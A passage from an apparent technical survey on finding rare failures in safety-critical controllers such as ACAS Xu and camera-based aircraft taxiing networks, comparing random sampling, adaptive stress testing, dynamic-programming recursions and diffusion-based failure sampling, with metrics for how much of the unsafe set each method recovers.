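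Input encoding can also cause jumps. In the 159-second collision that Bak and Tran found, ACAS Xu began advising a weak left turn when a faster intruder was ahead and to the right. It repeated that advisory for 86 seconds, by which time the intruder was almost directly behind. The intruder's bearing then went from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. The direction had changed by only 1.3 degrees, but the network's bearing input runs from −180 to 180, so it jumped from one end of the scale to the other. The advisory changed to a strong right turn, and 16 seconds later the aircraft were 471 feet apart, inside the 500-foot limit.

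Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause, but they did not test it. Rerunning that second with the bearing entered as −180.6 degrees, which is the same direction without the jump, could test this. But the bearing also wraps around in their other three published collisions without changing the advisory.

Controllers that use a camera can fail because of something that is visible from only a few positions. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from camera images. The aircraft veered off completely when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings. Performance was similar from all other starting points.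 On clear afternoons, performance also rose and fell as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. Switching off shadows in the simulator removed these fluctuations.

Random sampling could easily hit the failures at the crossing. Starts ranged over 2,000 metres of runway, so about 300 of the team's 4,000 random runs must have begun in that stretch. Retraining on evenly spread samples cut the share of runs that left the runway from 9.1 to 0.6 per cent, but the network still could not handle the crossing. Evenly spread training data contain few images of any one small area, so training can leave failures in the same places that evenly spread tests rarely visit.

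Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, found a finer pattern in a much smaller taxiing network. They added faint noise to the camera images to push the aircraft off course. The aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway if it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, and otherwise stayed on the taxiway. Under this noise, the failing starting positions therefore form short stretches that repeat with the dashes.

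Thin failure regions can also lie at the limit of what a vehicle can physically do. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes a car braking behind another. The car follows a simple braking model instead of a learned controller, and its starting states came from a set that an earlier calculation classed as safe. When the brakes were weaker than that calculation assumed, the car crashed from a small region at the set's boundary. Ordinary random sampling is unlikely to capture this region well.

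### When near misses guide a search

A falsifier can find a thin region quickly if runs that start near it come close to failing. The strip in the invented system is 0.5 long and 0.002 wide. If the score falls steadily toward the strip from a distance of 0.1 on every side, the area within that distance is about 0.13, so about one random start in eight gives the falsifier a useful signal. From there, it can reach the strip by halving the distance seven times. Even with several simulations per halving, the search needs a few dozen in all, compared with an average of 1,000 for random search.

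The score may instead be flat up to the edge of the strip. If the controller passes the obstacle with a wide margin on both sides of the strip, a run that starts just outside the strip scores as well as any other safe run. The search then has no slope to follow towards the strip and does no better than random search. It may do worse if the score slopes towards the disc.

ACAS Xu probably has both kinds of region. In Bak and Tran's flight model, the closest distance between the aircraft varies smoothly with the starting state as long as the sequence of advisories stays the same, but it can jump when an advisory changes. A search can therefore follow the distance down to a collision if it starts from a state with the same advisory sequence, but from other states the distance may give no sign of the collision.

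Some systems have no natural score. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) gives the example of a car with a neural controller on an obstructed track. The usual robustness score is not well defined there, because the car's state and the regions on the track belong to different spaces.

### ACAS Xu in 300 million random encounters

Bak and Tran compared their backward search with random simulation on the original ACAS Xu networks, which are learned. The ground truth is a set of individual collisions that the backward search found and that were reproduced by simulating the original system. They did not collect the whole unsafe set, so recall can't be calculated, but the comparison shows that random sampling missed certain kinds of known collision.

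Bak and Tran drew both speeds, the intruder's bearing and its relative heading uniformly from their full ranges, and started the aircraft just outside the system's operating range. One batch had 1.5 million encounters, as many as an earlier evaluation of the networks. That evaluation included sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, so the noise could have caused its collisions. Bak and Tran left both out, so the system itself caused any collision.

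They ran 100 batches for each of two cases. In one, the aircraft fly at the same altitude throughout. In the other, their vertical separation changes, and they reach the same altitude after 25 to 160 seconds. The second case counts as a collision only if the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally at that moment.

The hit probability, h, is the chance that one random encounter ends in a collision. Solving the random-search formula for the number of runs, n, that give a 95 per cent chance of at least one collision yields

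n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − h) ≈ 3/h

| | Same altitude | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Collisions in 150 million runs | 1,707 | 7 |
| Hit probability | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Runs for a 95% chance of a collision | 263,000 | 64 million |
| Fastest own aircraft in a sampled collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Own aircraft's speed in a collision from the backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

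The figure of 64 million is rough because it rests on seven collisions, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 31 million to 160 million. A single batch of 1.5 million encounters would contain no collisions 93 per cent of the time, so a team that stopped there would probably conclude that aircraft with changing vertical separation never collide. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the contest limit as 1,500 simulations per run. Uniform sampling within that limit would find even a same-altitude collision in only 1.7 per cent of runs.

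Much of this rarity comes from geometry. The encounters start on a ring about 390,000 feet in circumference. For given speeds and headings, the starts that lead straight to a collision form a band 1,000 feet wide. If neither aircraft turned, about one encounter in 390 would therefore bring them within 500 feet of each other. ACAS Xu reduces this to one in 88,000.

Starting every encounter on a collision course could reduce the number of simulations needed, but it would miss collisions that the system itself causes. Bak and Tran found one in which the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the controlled aircraft flies at 114. If both flew straight from the start, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. Instead, the system orders a series of right turns that take its aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two end up 254 feet apart.

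Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built ten scenarios around collision courses and proved the system safe in all of them, with one advisory every two seconds instead of every second. In one set of proofs, the aircraft's starting position could vary by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other. Even a proof that covers a sizeable area around each scenario can leave out the places where the system fails.

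Timing may explain most of the difference between the two flight cases. Collisions were 244 times rarer in the case with changing vertical separation than in the other. At typical closing speeds, the aircraft stay within 500 feet of each other for about a second, while the countdown can start anywhere in a 135-second range, so the chance that it ends while they are that close is roughly one in 135. Because there were only seven collisions, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 120 to 600. Timing alone could therefore explain the difference, although this case also uses different networks. Adding one input to the test can make failures more than a hundred times rarer even if the controller is no better.

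### What the speeds show

In the same-altitude collisions, the controlled aircraft flew at an average of 133.4 feet per second, close to its minimum of 100, and the intruder at 997.8. A slow aircraft has trouble getting out of the way of a fast one. Sampling found no collisions when the controlled aircraft flew faster than 452.3 feet per second, and those speeds make up 68 per cent of its permitted range. An engineer who relied on the samples could easily conclude that all of them are safe.

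None of the 150 million runs produced a collision above that speed, so such collisions probably occur less than once in 50 million random encounters. They would then make up less than 0.2 per cent of the same-altitude unsafe set, measured by how often random encounters hit it. A search could miss all of them and still have a volume recall above 99.8 per cent.

The result for changing vertical separation is much weaker. If a third of all collisions involved fast aircraft, a sample of seven would still include no such collisions about 6 per cent of the time. The samples therefore give little information about what share of these collisions involve fast aircraft.

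The backward search also had the advantage of covering a narrower range of speeds. Bak and Tran found the collision at 964.1 feet per second after restricting the controlled aircraft to speeds between 950 and 1,000 and repeatedly refining the cells. Only about 7 million of the 150 million random encounters in this flight case fell within that range. Drawing all 150 million from that range would have given random sampling 22 times as many chances to find the collision, but Bak and Tran did not report trying this.

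Bak and Tran's averages for the sampled collisions show a fast intruder and a slow controlled aircraft. They write that most of these collisions involved the opposite, so that sentence must have the two aircraft reversed.

They also compare the slowest intruder in any sampled collision, at 927.6 feet per second, with one at 390.1 feet per second in a collision from the backward search. The comparison is between like cases, because the detailed record of the second collision lists it as same-altitude flight. Their use of that same 159-second collision to justify the range of the countdown suggests otherwise, because the countdown exists only when vertical separation changes.

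The minimum of 927.6 is also doubtful because it is inconsistent with the mean of 997.8 and standard deviation of 147.5 reported for the sampled intruder speeds. For values between a minimum m and a maximum M with mean μ, the standard deviation cannot exceed √((M − μ)(μ − m)). With a minimum of 927.6 and the permitted maximum of 1,200, that limit is 119. If the mean and standard deviation are correct, at least one sampled collision involved an intruder flying at about 890 feet per second or slower. The gap between the sampled collisions and the one at 390.1 would then be smaller than reported, but the published figures don't show by how much. The speeds of the controlled aircraft pass the same check.

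### A second set of collision rates

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, ran eight tests of one million random simulations each, varying different inputs in each test and holding the others fixed. The intruder again flew straight. The table's column headings give the collision rates as percentages, but its caption describes them as collisions per million simulations. The caption can't be right, because many of the rates are below 1 and a count of collisions must be a whole number. If the rates are percentages, those for straight flight all correspond to whole numbers of collisions.

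The percentages also agree with the earlier study. When all inputs varied at the same altitude, the rate was 0.0008 per cent, or 8 collisions in a million runs. At Bak and Tran's rate, the expected number is 11.4, and 8 or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. One entry in a second table, 0.00009 per cent, would mean 0.9 of a collision, so it is probably a misprint.

| Inputs that vary | Collisions per million runs, same altitude |
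|---|---|
| Both speeds | 5,963 |
| Intruder's position | 2,333 |
| Intruder's heading | 2,258 |
| Position and heading | 687 |
| Position and intruder's speed | 258 |
| Both speeds and heading | 22 |
| Position and both speeds | 4 |
| All of these | 8 |

Failures that are common in one slice of the input space can be very rare across the whole space. Each test that fixed the controlled aircraft's speed set it between 109 and 133 feet per second, in the slow range where most collisions occur. The fixed values differ from test to test, so the failure rate declines unevenly and is slightly higher in the last test than in the one before it.

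Random testing needs about 374,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of a collision in the last test, but about 500 are enough when only the two speeds vary. Sheikhi and Bak's conclusion that random testing has difficulty falsifying all of these properties therefore does not hold for the two-speed test.

When vertical separation changed, six of the eight tests produced no collisions, including the one that varied everything. This is unsurprising, since at the earlier study's rate we would expect 0.05 collisions in a million runs.

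The collision rates also depend on how the intruder flies. When it turned steadily at one of the four turn rates, the test that varied everything produced 411 to 599 collisions per million at the same altitude, at least 50 times as many as when it flew straight. The unsafe set is therefore tiny only under Bak and Tran's assumption that the intruder flies straight.

### The runway marking

Chakraborty and Bansal confirmed that a side marking was misleading their learned taxiing controller. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely from the same start. They also blended the brighter marking from the morning image into the night-time image, in which the marking had been too dark to matter. The network's error in estimating the aircraft's position grew as they made the marking brighter.

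They report that random search needed an average of 145 simulations to find this failure once, which they attribute to "precise, sparsely-located starting positions". Each simulation therefore has about a 0.7 per cent chance of finding it, and about 433 simulations give a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once. At six seconds each, those simulations take 43 minutes, whereas their Hamilton–Jacobi computation took 6.5 hours. This failure is therefore a poor example of one that random search can't find. It is about 600 times as likely as a same-altitude collision in ACAS Xu.

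The computed set was more useful than random runs for recognising the problem. A random run that ends off the runway does not show why it failed, and a tester may see many other failures first. Chakraborty and Bansal noticed that the unsafe set was unusually large at 110 metres along the runway, followed one run from there and saw the marking in the images from that run.

### Guided searches on similar controllers

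Both comparisons used random sampling as the baseline, so they do not show that a guided falsifier or adaptive stress testing (AST) would miss the same failures. No study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have used a guided method to search either controller's starting states and compared the failures it found with a separately computed unsafe set.

*Coverage Explorer* (2023) comes close to such a measurement for ACAS Xu. It generated tests for the neural system in a closed loop, with the same simple kind of flight model, and compared its results with those of other test generators. However, its search aims to cover the system's behaviour, and high coverage does not guarantee high recall. Lee and colleagues used AST on a prototype from the wider ACAS X family that uses tables instead of neural networks. They found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them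 to the developers, but without a complete set to compare against, they could not tell which categories they had missed.

For taxiing aircraft, guided searches have mostly looked for disturbances instead of starting states. Julian and colleagues first ran 400 random simulations without disturbances. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline. They then used AST, allowing each pixel's brightness to change by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. AST found disturbances that steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 21 one-second steps, first right and then sharply left. With random noise under the same limit, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

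Both versions used the same tree search to choose the sequence, but they produced the noise for each image differently. One used a neural-network verification tool to find the most damaging pattern, and the other picked the most damaging of 5,000 random patterns. The result shows that the verification tool helped, but it does not compare guided with random search over whole sequences.

*GUARDIAN* (2026) also attacks a taxiing controller's observations. It uses gradients to estimate which change to each observation would do the most damage, and the altered observations lead the aircraft to violate its safety limit. Without the attack, the controller is safe from most starting states, so the attack does not help to map the starting states that are unsafe on their own.

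A guided search might well find some of the ACAS Xu collisions that random sampling missed. The one at 964.1 feet per second ended with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. Slightly different starts that receive the same advisories should end just outside it, and a falsifier that scores distance would rate them as near misses. The falsifier would still have to reach that part of the input space, and a search that generates new tests from its best earlier ones would probably stay among the far more common collisions of slow aircraft. Standard AST would not reward the search for leaving them either, because every collision earns the same reward if all starting states are equally likely and there are no disturbances.

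## Rare disturbance sequences

Even a system with only two state variables can have far too many disturbance sequences to simulate. If each step allows two disturbances, there are 1,024 sequences of 10 steps and about 10³⁰ of 100 steps. A pendulum's state, however, is just one angle and one speed at every step, and its future depends only on those two numbers, the time left and the disturbances still to come. Dynamic programming uses this fact to compute exact answers about all sequences from a table of states.

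### Working backward over states

Without disturbances, the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion compares each state with the one that follows it. With disturbances, a state can have several successors, and the worst-case recursion uses the most dangerous one. If s is the state, x the disturbance and f(s, x) the next state, then

V(s, t) = min{ l(s), min over x of V(f(s, x), t + 1) }, with V(s, T) = l(s)

As before, l(s) is zero or negative exactly when s is a failure, so V is zero or negative exactly when at least one permissible sequence leads from the state to failure by the time limit T. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version in which a controller first picks the action that keeps V as large as possible. The version here omits that choice because a tester examines a finished controller,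 which has only one action in each state.

The probability recursion computes how likely a failure is instead of whether one is possible. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, define v(s) as the probability that a run from s ends in failure:

- v(s) = 1 if s is a failure
- v(s) = 0 if the run has ended without a failure
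- v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′) otherwise, summed over all disturbances x, where s′ = f(s, x)

When runs have a time limit, the time left is part of the state. Both recursions work backward one step at a time from the end of the run, so the computation grows linearly with the number of steps. It still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) points out for grid methods.

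The state must also include everything that affects the rest of the run. For example, it must include the current gust if gusts of wind last several steps, and the last few sensor readings if the controller averages them. The worst-case recursion also needs a limit on the size of each disturbance. Disturbances have no maximum size under a Gaussian model, so nearly every state could have some failing sequence, however improbable.

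### A ten-step example

An invented system starts at position zero. At each of 10 steps, a push moves it one unit with probability 0.1. Otherwise, the controller returns it to zero. The system fails if it reaches five units, so a sequence fails if it contains five pushes in a row.

The first such run of pushes can begin at step 1, with probability 0.1⁵, or at any of steps 2 to 6. A later start requires a step without a push just before it, which gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.1⁵ for each of the five later starts. The total failure probability is

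0.1⁵ × (1 + 5 × 0.9) = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵

or about one run in 18,000. By the same reasoning, 32 + 5 × 16 = 112 of the 1,024 sequences fail, but they are far from equally likely:

| Pushes in the sequence | Failing sequences | Share of failing sequences | Share of failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5.4% | 64% |
| 6 | 25 | 22.3% | 30% |
| 7 | 40 | 35.7% | 5% |
| 8 to 10 | 41 | 36.6% | 0.5% |

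The six likeliest sequences contain five consecutive pushes and nothing else. Each carries 10.7 per cent of the failure probability.

The probability recursion reaches the same total without listing sequences. With one step left, failure is possible only from position 4, with probability 0.1. With five steps left, the failure probability from position 0 is 0.00001, and each further step adds 0.000009, which gives 0.000055 with ten steps left. The computation takes 5 positions × 10 steps × 2 possibilities = 100 updates. A run of 100 steps would take 1,000 updates.

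These counts assume that every sequence has ten steps, even if the system fails earlier. Many simulators stop at the failure, which leaves only 32 different failing runs. The most likely run consists of five immediate pushes and accounts for 18 per cent of the failure probability, and the six most likely together account for 85 per cent. Experimenters who report a share of failing sequences therefore have to say whether their runs stop at the failure.

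### Scoring AST against the recursions

The worst-case recursion lets an experimenter test whether adaptive stress testing (AST) finds a failure from every state that can lead to one. The experimenter runs AST from a sample of states with V ≤ 0 and reports the share of those states from which AST returns at least one failure. This score requires no radius, because AST either finds a failure from a state or does not.

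In the example, five starting positions and 1 to 10 remaining steps make 50 combinations, and 40 of them have a failing sequence. Failures are much harder to find in some of these 40 than in others. An immediate push is enough to cause failure from position 4 with ten steps left, but only one of the 32 possible sequences fails from position 0 with five steps left. A search that does well in the middle of the unsafe set may therefore do badly at its edge, so the experimenter should report results at the edge separately.

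Recall weighted by likelihood is the total probability of the distinct failing sequences that AST found, divided by v at the starting state, which comes from the probability recursion. In the example, a search that returns one of the six likeliest sequences scores 10.7 per cent, and a search that returns all six scores 64 per cent. When disturbances vary continuously, the experimenter must either round them to a finite set or count the region around each failure.

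AST searches for the single most likely failure, which a small change to the recursion can also find. If m(s) is 1 at a failure and otherwise the largest value of p(x | s) m(s′) over x, then m at the starting state is the probability of the most likely failing sequence.

*LEAP-CBF* (2026) learns an approximation of a related quantity, the least total disturbance effort that leads to failure. In its example, a car drives upward past a round obstacle. By this measure, states above the obstacle are the most robust, because a disturbance would have to turn the car around to cause a collision. If effort is the sum of squared disturbances, and the disturbances are Gaussian with equal variance, the sequence that leads to failure with the least effort is also the most likely one.

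### Why AST returns variants of one failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* used a scenario in which two cars drove towards a crossing while a pedestrian stepped out from each side. A rule-based driver model, not a learned controller, drove the cars. A failure occurred if the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. Ordinary adaptive stress testing returned 25 failures, and in all of them the lead car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it.

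The reward makes this outcome likely. It subtracted at least 10,000 points for a run without a failure, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between car and pedestrian. For an unusual disturbance, it subtracted only a measure of its distance from the average disturbance. Once the search has found a failure, small variations on it keep most of the reward, but to reach a different kind of failure, the search has to go through safe runs with heavy penalties.

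The ten-step system shows the effect if pushes can also come from the opposite side, with probability 0.05. Five of these in a row are 32 times less likely than five ordinary pushes, so the reward is lower by ln 32, about 3.5. Adding one unnecessary push to the usual failure lowers the reward by only about 2. A search that changes one step at a time would also have to undo the failure it has found before it could produce the opposite one. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because the search trains on the runs it generates. As it gets better at causing one failure, it generates fewer runs that might lead to another.

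The 25 failures were also the most that AST could return in the experiment, which ranked failures by reward. Other kinds of failure could have occurred during the search but ranked too low to appear.

Adding a reward for paths that differ from earlier failures changed the mix of failures that AST found. With the same number of iterations, it returned 15 failures in which a pedestrian walked up to the car, 4 in which the lead car braked too little and 6 in which the second car followed too closely. The last two kinds point to faults that an engineer could fix. The experiment covered one scenario, and without a computed unsafe set there is no way to tell whether a fourth kind exists.

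The same paper also tested a definition that counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke a set of driving rules for more than a chosen share of the run. Ordinary AST mostly found collisions that were not the car's fault. Under the new definition, the car broke the rules for more than a quarter of the run in most of the collisions found. The change removes uninteresting failures from the unsafe set itself, so recall before and after it is measured against different sets. Lee and colleagues narrow the set differently, by searching for the most likely sequence that makes the tested system fail but not a baseline system. This search can still converge on one kind of failure within the smaller set.

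*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses states that experts consider critical. These can direct AST to failures it would otherwise miss, but they help less with failures the experts did not expect.

### Drawing failures in proportion to their probability

If v is known, there is no need to search for one best sequence. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer show that a tester can draw failing sequences in exactly the right proportions by choosing each disturbance with probability

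π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s)

This rule makes a disturbance more likely if failure is more likely after it. When the probabilities along a run are multiplied, every v cancels except the first and the last. The last v is 1 if the run fails, so the rule generates a failing sequence with probability equal to its original probability divided by the first v. This quotient is the sequence's share of the total failure probability. The last v is 0 if the run is safe, so the rule never generates safe runs.

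In the ten-step system, the rule raises the probability of a push at the first step from 0.1 to about 0.25. If the system is still at zero with five steps left, the rule makes a push certain. On average, fifty draws would find sequences that account for 78 per cent of the failure probability. Random simulation would need about 900,000 runs to produce fifty failures.

Corso and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that turns left across traffic under a rule-based controller. With one other car, rounding position and speed to 15 values each gave 900 states per car, or 810,000 combinations. At each step, the other driver behaved normally with probability 0.976 and otherwise braked, accelerated, switched the turn signal or changed the intention to turn. With the method, 16.7 per cent of 1,000 runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.8 per cent for random simulation, 5.0 per cent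 when all disturbances were equally likely and 0.9 per cent for the cross-entropy method.

An exact version of the rule would produce a failure every time from any state that has a failing sequence. The starting conditions varied, so some of the safe runs may have started where no collision was possible. Others may have been safe because the grid was coarse. Counting the starts with v greater than zero would separate the two causes.

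The collisions were also less likely than those from random simulation, with an average log-likelihood of −0.66 compared with −0.31. This may not be an error either, because random simulation produces most of its failures from the most dangerous starts, whereas the rule gives every start the same number of attempts. To reproduce the overall distribution, a tester would also have to choose the starts in proportion to v.

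With four other cars, a full table would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries, so the team solved each pair of cars separately and trained a neural network to combine the results. They also let only one other driver act at each step, which cut the number of possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28. The failure rate was 22.2 per cent, compared with 0.11 per cent for random simulation. However, v was no longer exact, and the search could not find collisions that require two drivers to act at the same moment. Neither experiment included AST.

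### Diffusion-based failure sampling

When the table would be too large, a generative model can learn to produce failing sequences instead. Delecki and colleagues used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a realistic sample remains. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 disturbance sequences from the model p, simulate them and record the robustness of each run.
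2. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences for a requested robustness.
3. Request 10,000 new sequences with robustness values between the current threshold and failure, and simulate them.
4. Lower the threshold to the level that the worst half of the new runs reached (the worst 30 per cent for the F-16), but never below the failure level.
5. Add the new runs to the data, retrain on all runs below the previous threshold and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

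The training data are not corrected for likelihood, so if one round produces too many sequences of one kind, the next may repeat the error. The experiments have to test whether the final proportions are right.

They compared the diffusion model with AST, which used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with a cross-entropy method that fits two bell-shaped distributions. All three had the same number of simulations and ran with five random seeds. None of the tested controllers was learned:

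| Problem | Numbers per sequence | Training simulations | Reference simulations | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random numbers | 2 | 50,000 | 10 million | 1 in 274,000 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 50,000 | 20 million | 1 in 4,800 |
| Road intersection | 96 | 100,000 | 6 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 100,000 | 2 billion | 1 in 1.8 million |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 in 9,000 |

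The first problem has no controller. It fails when one Gaussian number is at least 3 and the other is at least 3 or at most −3. Its failure probability follows from this definition, and the published estimate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ is about ten times too high. The pendulum fails if random torques tip it more than 30 degrees to either side. In the intersection problem, errors in the controller's observations cause a near-collision, and in the lander problem they cause a landing outside the pad.

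The reference set for each problem is 1,000 failures from random simulation. For a reference failure y, let r(y) be the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in that set. The two scores compare N reference failures with M generated ones, using k = 5:

density = (1 / kM) × Σ over generated failures g of (number of reference failures y with g within r(y))

coverage = (number of reference failures y with at least one g within r(y)) / N

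Coverage is witness recall with a separate radius for each reference failure, small where failures are close together and large where they are far apart. Density measures whether the generated failures lie where real ones are common. It can exceed 1, and a generator that produces only one common kind of failure can score well on it. The distances are between the paths the system follows, so two different disturbance sequences with the same effect count as the same failure.

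With 1,000 reference failures and 1,000 generated ones, even a perfect generator would score only about 97 per cent coverage. It misses a reference failure y if the five other failures nearest to y, from both sets combined, are all reference failures, which has a probability of about (1/2)⁵, or 3 per cent. A generator that finds only one of two equally likely kinds of failure would score about 50 per cent.

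The diffusion model had the highest density and coverage on all five problems. AST and the cross-entropy method stayed below 50 per cent coverage on the two-number problem, the pendulum and the lander. On the first two of these, that is roughly what one would expect from methods that converge on one of two symmetrical failures, although the cross-entropy method had a separate bell curve available for each of the two failures.

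The diffusion model's lead was largest on the high-dimensional problems with rare failures. In a test of the method's design on the simple two-dimensional problem, the model covered an average of 84 per cent, with a spread of 6 points between runs. Without the requested robustness as an input, it needed twice as many rounds and covered 80 per cent, though the difference in coverage is too small to mean much.

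AST had a high failure rate on the lander, where failures are rarest, because it trains a policy to cause one likely failure reliably. The diffusion model's failure rate was above 66 per cent on both the lander and the F-16. These rates describe what each trained generator produces, so they do not measure how many kinds of failure AST found during training.

### The same scores in a driving study

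Wang and colleagues used density and coverage for a car with a fixed driving policy at an intersection. Unlike the earlier experiments, theirs varied the starting positions and speeds. Collecting the reference failures took three weeks on a computer cluster:

| Other car comes from | Reference simulations | Reference failures | Coverage: diffusion / cross-entropy | Density: diffusion / cross-entropy |
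|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707 million | 1,028 | 80% / no failures | 0.90 / none |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 90% / 48% | 0.96 / 0.67 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 43% / 24% | 0.87 / 0.77 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 78% / 38% | 0.89 / 0.64 |

The result for the west shows why density cannot replace coverage. Most of the diffusion model's collisions were realistic, but they left out more than half of the reference failures.

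The coverage figures are not quite comparable between directions because the reference sets differ in size. A larger set has closer neighbours and therefore smaller radii. If the study used five neighbours and about 1,000 generated failures, a perfect generator would score about 88 per cent for the north and 97 per cent for the others. The diffusion model's 90 per cent for the north would then be about as high as a perfect generator's score.

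In the south, some of the missed failures differed from the rest only in how the cars swerved after the collision. Ending each path at the moment of failure would keep these differences from affecting the score.

The study did not test AST, so it says nothing about whether AST would do better or worse than the cross-entropy method.

### What a random reference set leaves out

A reference set from random simulation contains each kind of failure roughly in proportion to its probability. If one kind accounts for a share q of the failure probability, a set of N failures contains no example of it with probability (1 − q)^N. For N = 1,000, a kind with a share of 0.1 per cent is absent 37 per cent of the time, and one with a share of 0.3 per cent is absent 5 per cent of the time. When a kind is absent from the reference set, a generator that never produces it loses no coverage and can still score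 close to the maximum. On the lunar lander, a share of 0.1 per cent corresponds to one landing in 1.8 billion, so the two billion reference simulations would produce only about one example.

A few examples of a rare kind of failure in the reference set may not be enough to show whether a search finds that kind. If the set contains five or fewer, each has at most four neighbours of its own kind, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is of another kind and its radius extends that far. Generated failures of the common kind can then fall within that radius and count as finding the rare one. Requiring a match to be of the same kind would prevent this, if the tester can tell the kinds apart.

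Missing a kind with ten examples would lower coverage by about one percentage point. That is much less than the six-point spread between runs on the two-number problem, so an experimenter would probably not notice the drop.

Failures this rare add little to the risk if the disturbance model is right. They matter more if the model understates some disturbance, or once engineers have repaired the common failures. In ACAS Xu, a random reference set of 1,000 same-altitude collisions would probably include none of the known collisions involving fast aircraft, because a sample of 1,707 included none.

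The probability recursion avoids this problem because it adds up every sequence, including those with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, although rounding states to a grid can still hide a narrow region. The experimenter can run it separately for each kind of failure, first setting v to 1 for a fall to the left and 0 for a fall to the right, then swapping the values. This gives the exact probability of each kind, and the rule π can generate examples of the rare kind directly.

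### A learned controller with two state variables

In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) tested a pendulum that would suit this approach. They trained its controller, a small neural network, by reinforcement learning. The state is only the angle and its rate of change, and a disturbance sequence is 50 random torques. The pendulum fails when it leans 0.5 radians from vertical, beyond which the motor can't bring it back.

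The search used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the simulation to move between failing sequences, and ran ten separate chains to reach different kinds of failure. Of 10,000 sampled sequences, 98 per cent failed, compared with 0.3 per cent for random simulation. The pendulum fell in both directions, with a mean log-likelihood of −17.4 for falls in the negative direction and −28.1 for falls in the positive one. The most likely failures were all negative, so a search for the single most likely failure would return a negative fall and miss the positive ones.

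These averages do not show how much of the failure probability comes from positive falls, because there could be many more sequences that end in a positive fall. The number of samples in each direction does not show this either, because a chain may stay near the kind of failure it started from.

The probability recursion could settle the question by providing an exact reference. A table with 200 angles, 200 speeds, 50 steps and 21 torque values needs 42 million updates, which an ordinary computer could probably finish within minutes. An experimenter could then run AST on the same network and report the share of each direction's failure probability that AST found. The 2023 experiment included neither AST nor an exact reference.

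The recursion would be much harder to apply to the paper's other learned controller, a neural network that lands a simulated spacecraft. That controller acts on a running estimate of the spacecraft's state, so the table would have to include the estimate and its uncertainty as well as the six physical variables.

### Learned adversaries and exact worst cases

Researchers also train neural networks to act as worst-case adversaries. A trained adversary may be weaker than the true worst case, so a controller can look safer than it is. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) trains a new adversary against each finished medical treatment policy, and states that the score is only an upper estimate of the policy's exact worst-case performance. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) finds that the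 best adversary settings for one controller do not carry over to another. An experimenter who tunes AST on one controller and reuses the settings on a second could therefore mistake a poor search for a safer controller.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) evaluates a fixed policy against its best adversary using a recursion instead of a trained opponent. This recursion is similar to the worst-case recursion for failures.

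Feng and colleagues compared learned worst-case behaviour with a numerical solution for a simple car with three state variables. Over 20,000 test states, the two success rates differed by only about 0.2 percentage points. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the two results agreed on individual states, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Feng and colleagues also trained the controller and the disturbance together, whereas a falsifier tests a fixed controller.

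The experiment with four state variables shows that a grid solution can itself be unreliable. A car had to avoid a person who was trying to cause a collision. In 20,000 simulated runs, the grid method classed the starting state as safe in 1,569 runs that ended in a collision, compared with 206 for the learned method. Some of these errors may come from each method's avoidance strategy rather than its map of safe states.

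Suppose the controller is fixed and AST uses only disturbances within the agreed limits. If AST finds a failure from a state that the worst-case recursion marks as safe, the reference is wrong at that state. An experimenter should check such cases by simulation and correct the reference before calculating recall.

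## Judging a search when the true unsafe set cannot be computed

Most controllers that engineers want to deploy have too many variables for anyone to compute the true unsafe set U. To judge a falsifier on such a controller, a tester can rely on the falsifier's recall on a smaller system. Alternatively, the tester can replace U with a statistical model of the failure boundary, a set of planted faults, or an estimate of what the search has not yet found.

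### What a result on a small system licenses

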